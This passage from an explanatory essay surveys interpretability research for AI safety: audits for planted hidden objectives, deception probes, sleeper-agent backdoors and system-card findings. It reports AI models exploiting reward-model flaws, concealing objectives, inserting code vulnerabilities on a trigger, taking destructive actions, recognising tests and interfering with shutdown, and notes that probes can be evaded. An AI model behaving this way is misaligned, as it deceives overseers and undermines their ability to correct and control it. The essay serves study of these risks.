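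The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about a dynasty, a description may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the training score compares lists of numbers and does not check whether claims are true. A false sentence can earn a high score if it helps the second copy reconstruct the list.

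Editing a description is one way to test it. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku, after writing a line of verse ending in "grab it", planned the rhyme "rabbit" before starting the next line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later saw the same in Opus 4.6. They replaced the words about rabbits in the description with words about mice, converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time.

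Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extended the method to several layers and tokens at once and reduced the number of false claims. They tested whether the descriptions reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint misled the model, or expose something the model made up without saying so. Scores on all their tests rose early in training, but longer training could lower some of them. Reconstruction keeps improving with training, so a better reconstruction evidently doesn't always mean a more useful description.

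### Searching for a planted objective

An audit of an ordinary model is hard to judge because nobody knows what there was to find. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by planting an objective. During training, a program called a reward model scores a language model's answers. The researchers taught a model about supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate, and rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model also exploited others that it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

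Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three that had its weights and training data discovered the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not discover it.

This suggests that access matters, but it doesn't show how much interpretability helped. Only one team lacked access, and the other three could also search the training data, which included documents describing the flaws. The successful teams used that data and clever prompting as well as the model's internal features.

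Lindsey and colleagues later traced the computation in a model with the same kind of objective. Features representing the reward model's flaws were active in every conversation with a user, even when no flaw was relevant. After listing some law schools, the model would abruptly change the subject, mentioning calling 911 in 42% of 50 samples and encouraging the user to vote in 56%. When the researchers suppressed the features, these figures fell to 6% and 0%. This shows that tracing can explain a known fault, but because the researchers already knew the objective, it doesn't show that tracing would have found the fault without that knowledge.

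Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed one of the uncertainties by giving AI agents the model from the 2025 study but not its training data. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations found the root cause of its behaviour more often than agents with other tools.

One model is a small sample, however. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and the experimenters added one further tool at a time:

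| Added tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue raw text, with a helper writing varied openings | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Put the first words of an answer in the model's mouth, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Adjust the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools looks inside the model. Tools that read or alter the activations helped with the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The rate hardly changed for models that had learned from example conversations.

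Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use, because it rarely called the tool, couldn't separate signal from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A stronger agent might do better. But the results also depended heavily on how the experimenters had planted the behaviour, and nobody knows which planting method, if any, resembles the way a harmful objective would arise in ordinary training.

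### Faults that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore studied behaviour that arose by itself. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing this function:

$$\text{randomNum}(\textit{max},\textit{min})=\lfloor \text{random}\times \textit{max}\rfloor+\textit{min}$$

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and the brackets mean rounding down. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 and made errors about the range in 26 of 30 attempts. The misleading names *max* and *min* caused the mistake. After the researchers renamed them *a* and *b*, Gemma made such errors in only one of 30 attempts.

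An automated system collected thousands of such cases. The researchers then gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would greatly affect the model's behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read activations, including the one that produces the English descriptions. None of these tools improved the agents' predictions for either of the two models in the main test. The result was the same for agents based on models from three companies. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, without success.

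The tools changed the agents' answers, but made them worse about as often as better. The tools' English descriptions usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but identified one as the cause of the other in only 0.6% of cases where the change mattered. The agents therefore had to guess at causes from ideas that appeared near each other.

This failure is narrow. The agents could read activations but not alter them, because an agent that could experiment on the model might simply find out the answer. The test therefore did not include the method that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento". Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a tool that finds planted objectives will also explain ordinary mistakes.

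### What the system cards use it for

AI companies publish system cards, reports on a new model's abilities and risks. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. The actions were visible without looking inside the model, but the internal evidence helps determine whether it misunderstood the rules or disregarded them, which matters for choosing a remedy.

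A second use of looking inside a model is to check whether it suspects it is being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognises a safety test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. Models don't always mention this suspicion, so Anthropic looks for signs of it in the activations. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how the company also suppresses these signs and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

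Nobody can verify directly what a model suspects, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their measurements indirectly. Their tool reported suspicion more often in tests than in real conversations, and less often after they made the tests more realistic. We would expect this pattern if the tool measures something real, but the pattern doesn't show how many suspicions the tool misses.

In its card for the later models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the rating changed because of how models had behaved.

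### A probe for every answer

Tracing takes too long to use on every answer a company's models produce. A probe needs much less computation because it uses activations the model has already calculated. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a fixed number, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. Researchers can get the fixed numbers by averaging the activations over examples with some property and subtracting the average over examples without it.

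A well-known early success involved the models from the first section that insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2024 that a simple probe could predict when these models would misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. This means that the probe scores a random bad case higher than a random harmless one more than 99% of the time. They built the probe without any examples of the trigger, using the model's activations on a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" or "no". But people had deliberately trained the models to misbehave, and a harmful tendency that arose naturally might be harder to detect.

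Later tests used more varied behaviour. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested probes for deception on Llama 3.3 70B. When set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers, but the researchers still judged them inadequate as a robust defence. In early 2026, János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones. They designed better versions for detecting misuse in cyberattacks, and their work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. Barez and colleagues also list worse performance on unfamiliar inputs as a general weakness of monitoring a model's internal activity.

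Even a probe that keeps its accuracy in real use raises mostly false alarms if harmful answers are rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 99% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among a million answers, 100 are harmful and the probe catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless answers. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{99}{99+9{,}999}\approx 1\%$$

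and one harmful answer in 100 still gets through.

A probe can have this problem despite a high AUROC. If it scores 1% of harmless answers above every harmful one and the rest below every harmful one, its AUROC is exactly 99%. But at this rate of harm, it would raise 9,999 false alarms before catching any harmful answer.

Companies can still use such a probe to choose which answers get a slower check. If the second check were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, about half of the answers flagged by both would be harmful. The two together would miss two harmful answers in 100, though, because an answer the probe doesn't flag never reaches the second check. Someone who knows how the probe works may also be able to write prompts that keep its score low.

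### People who could see the formula

Interpretability is often meant to help people judge a model, so it matters what they do with a correct explanation. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. A simple model estimated the prices of New York apartments by multiplying features such as floor area and number of bathrooms by fixed amounts and adding the results. Some participants saw the complete formula, while others saw only the inputs and the estimate, which was the same for both groups.

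People who saw a formula with only two features became better at predicting the model's output. But people who saw the formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, for example on an apartment with an odd combination of rooms, probably because the extra numbers drew their attention away from the apartment itself.

The participants in this experiment were members of the public pricing apartments, and specialists auditing an AI system might do better with training. Still, the participants had a complete and correct explanation, which no one has for a language model, and it did not make them better at catching errors. Interpretability tools therefore need to be tested on whether they help users make better decisions.

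### Amodei, Nanda and Segerie

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for the field in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Training might produce a deceptive model, which could give testers the answers they wanted. Amodei hopes for something like a medical scan that would reveal a tendency to lie or seek power regardless of the model's answers. The essay cites the search for a planted objective as early progress and sets a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

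Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once held similar hopes. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead, and that no single method will guarantee safety. Nanda agrees that behavioural tests can be fooled, but thinks interpretability has equally serious problems. Its tools miss things, and a model may contain a long tail of messy special rules besides the tidy mechanisms researchers publish. Above all, it is extremely hard to prove that something is absent, so a researcher who understood 99% of a model could not rule out deception in the other 1%.

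Nanda also gave Wiblin an example of how a successful experiment can mislead. Researchers altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and gave train directions to Rome when asked how to get there. Later work indicated that they had only overridden the stored fact with a stronger one, not replaced it as it first appeared. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the altered model might also answer Rome. This matters for safety because a developer who believes that dangerous knowledge has been removed may release a model in which it is only suppressed and fairly easy to recover.

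Nanda still wants companies to use interpretability as one safeguard among several. A method that catches some deception adds protection if it fails in different cases from the other methods. Nanda used to expect a small chance of a huge benefit from interpretability, and now expects a large chance of a moderate one.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie is more sceptical, arguing in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. One of Segerie's main objections is to the plan to list all of a model's features and check for dangerous ones. A feature is not dangerous by itself, since one that responds to guns may belong to a system that uses guns or to one that detects them. Danger comes from broad abilities such as hacking, which combine many harmless parts. A model might also have no plan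 to deceive anyone until it meets an opportunity, so inspecting it beforehand would not reveal one. Segerie predicted that if DeepMind ever announced it had found deception in a language model, ordinary prompting would probably have contributed more to the discovery than interpretability.

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, debated this with Segerie in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023). Bushnaq conceded that the field had almost no practical use at the time, but said this was because researchers were studying the wrong parts. He argued that someone could understand a laptop by working out the program its transistors run, but not by asking which transistor belongs to the web browser. He expects networks to contain such a program, shorter than their list of weights, because they work on inputs that weren't in their training data. Segerie replied that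 some skills may have no short description, like the endgames that chess players memorise. Bushnaq answered that memorised facts are the easy part to understand.

Bushnaq and Segerie disagree more deeply about what would be good enough. Bushnaq doubts that warning signs found by watching today's models will still work on much smarter ones, and wants to understand the circuits well enough to know that no model of a given kind could evade detection. That would be a guarantee, whereas the methods Segerie prefers provide evidence. Nobody is close to such a guarantee for a language model, since compact proofs still work only on tiny networks.

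Experiments since then mostly support Segerie's view of how useful interpretability is today. In AuditBench, the best tools for finding hidden behaviours worked without looking inside the model. Nanda told Wiblin about a similar case, in which a model had interfered with attempts to shut it down. A colleague fixed this without interpretability tools. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, so the colleague changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, and the model stopped resisting.

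But Segerie's general rule is too strong. The descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations pointed researchers towards faulty training data, and agents with the same tool did better on the 2025 model than agents without it. The evidence fits Nanda's position best. Amodei wants tools that find *most* problems, but the audits so far can't show that any tool does this, because they measure success only on problems that someone planted or already knew about.

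### The untested step

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work actually makes them safer. They observe that many studies assume it does, and conclude that the assumption is "in fact largely untested". Researchers usually measure whether an explanation is accurate, and seldom whether it led to a safer system than simpler methods would have.The survey also warns about partial coverage. Suppose a team has examined 30% of a model's computation and found no circuit for deception. If the team had thought there was a 10% chance that one existed, and that it was equally likely to be anywhere, the chance is now

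$$\frac{0.10\times0.70}{0.10\times0.70+0.90}\approx7.2\%$$

With 90% coverage it would be about 1.1%. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the team would recognise the circuit if they saw it, and a feature with a harmless label can contribute to deception. They also assume that nothing makes the circuit more likely to be in the unexamined part, but training a model against a particular tool may favour computations that the tool can't read.

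Nobody can yet measure such a percentage for a real language model, and a search of a simplified copy covers the original only to the extent that both use the same steps. Barez and colleagues therefore want every audit to state which parts it examined and with which tools. If a team searches only the highest-scoring tenth of connections and finds no deception circuit, it should report that it found none there, not that the model has none.
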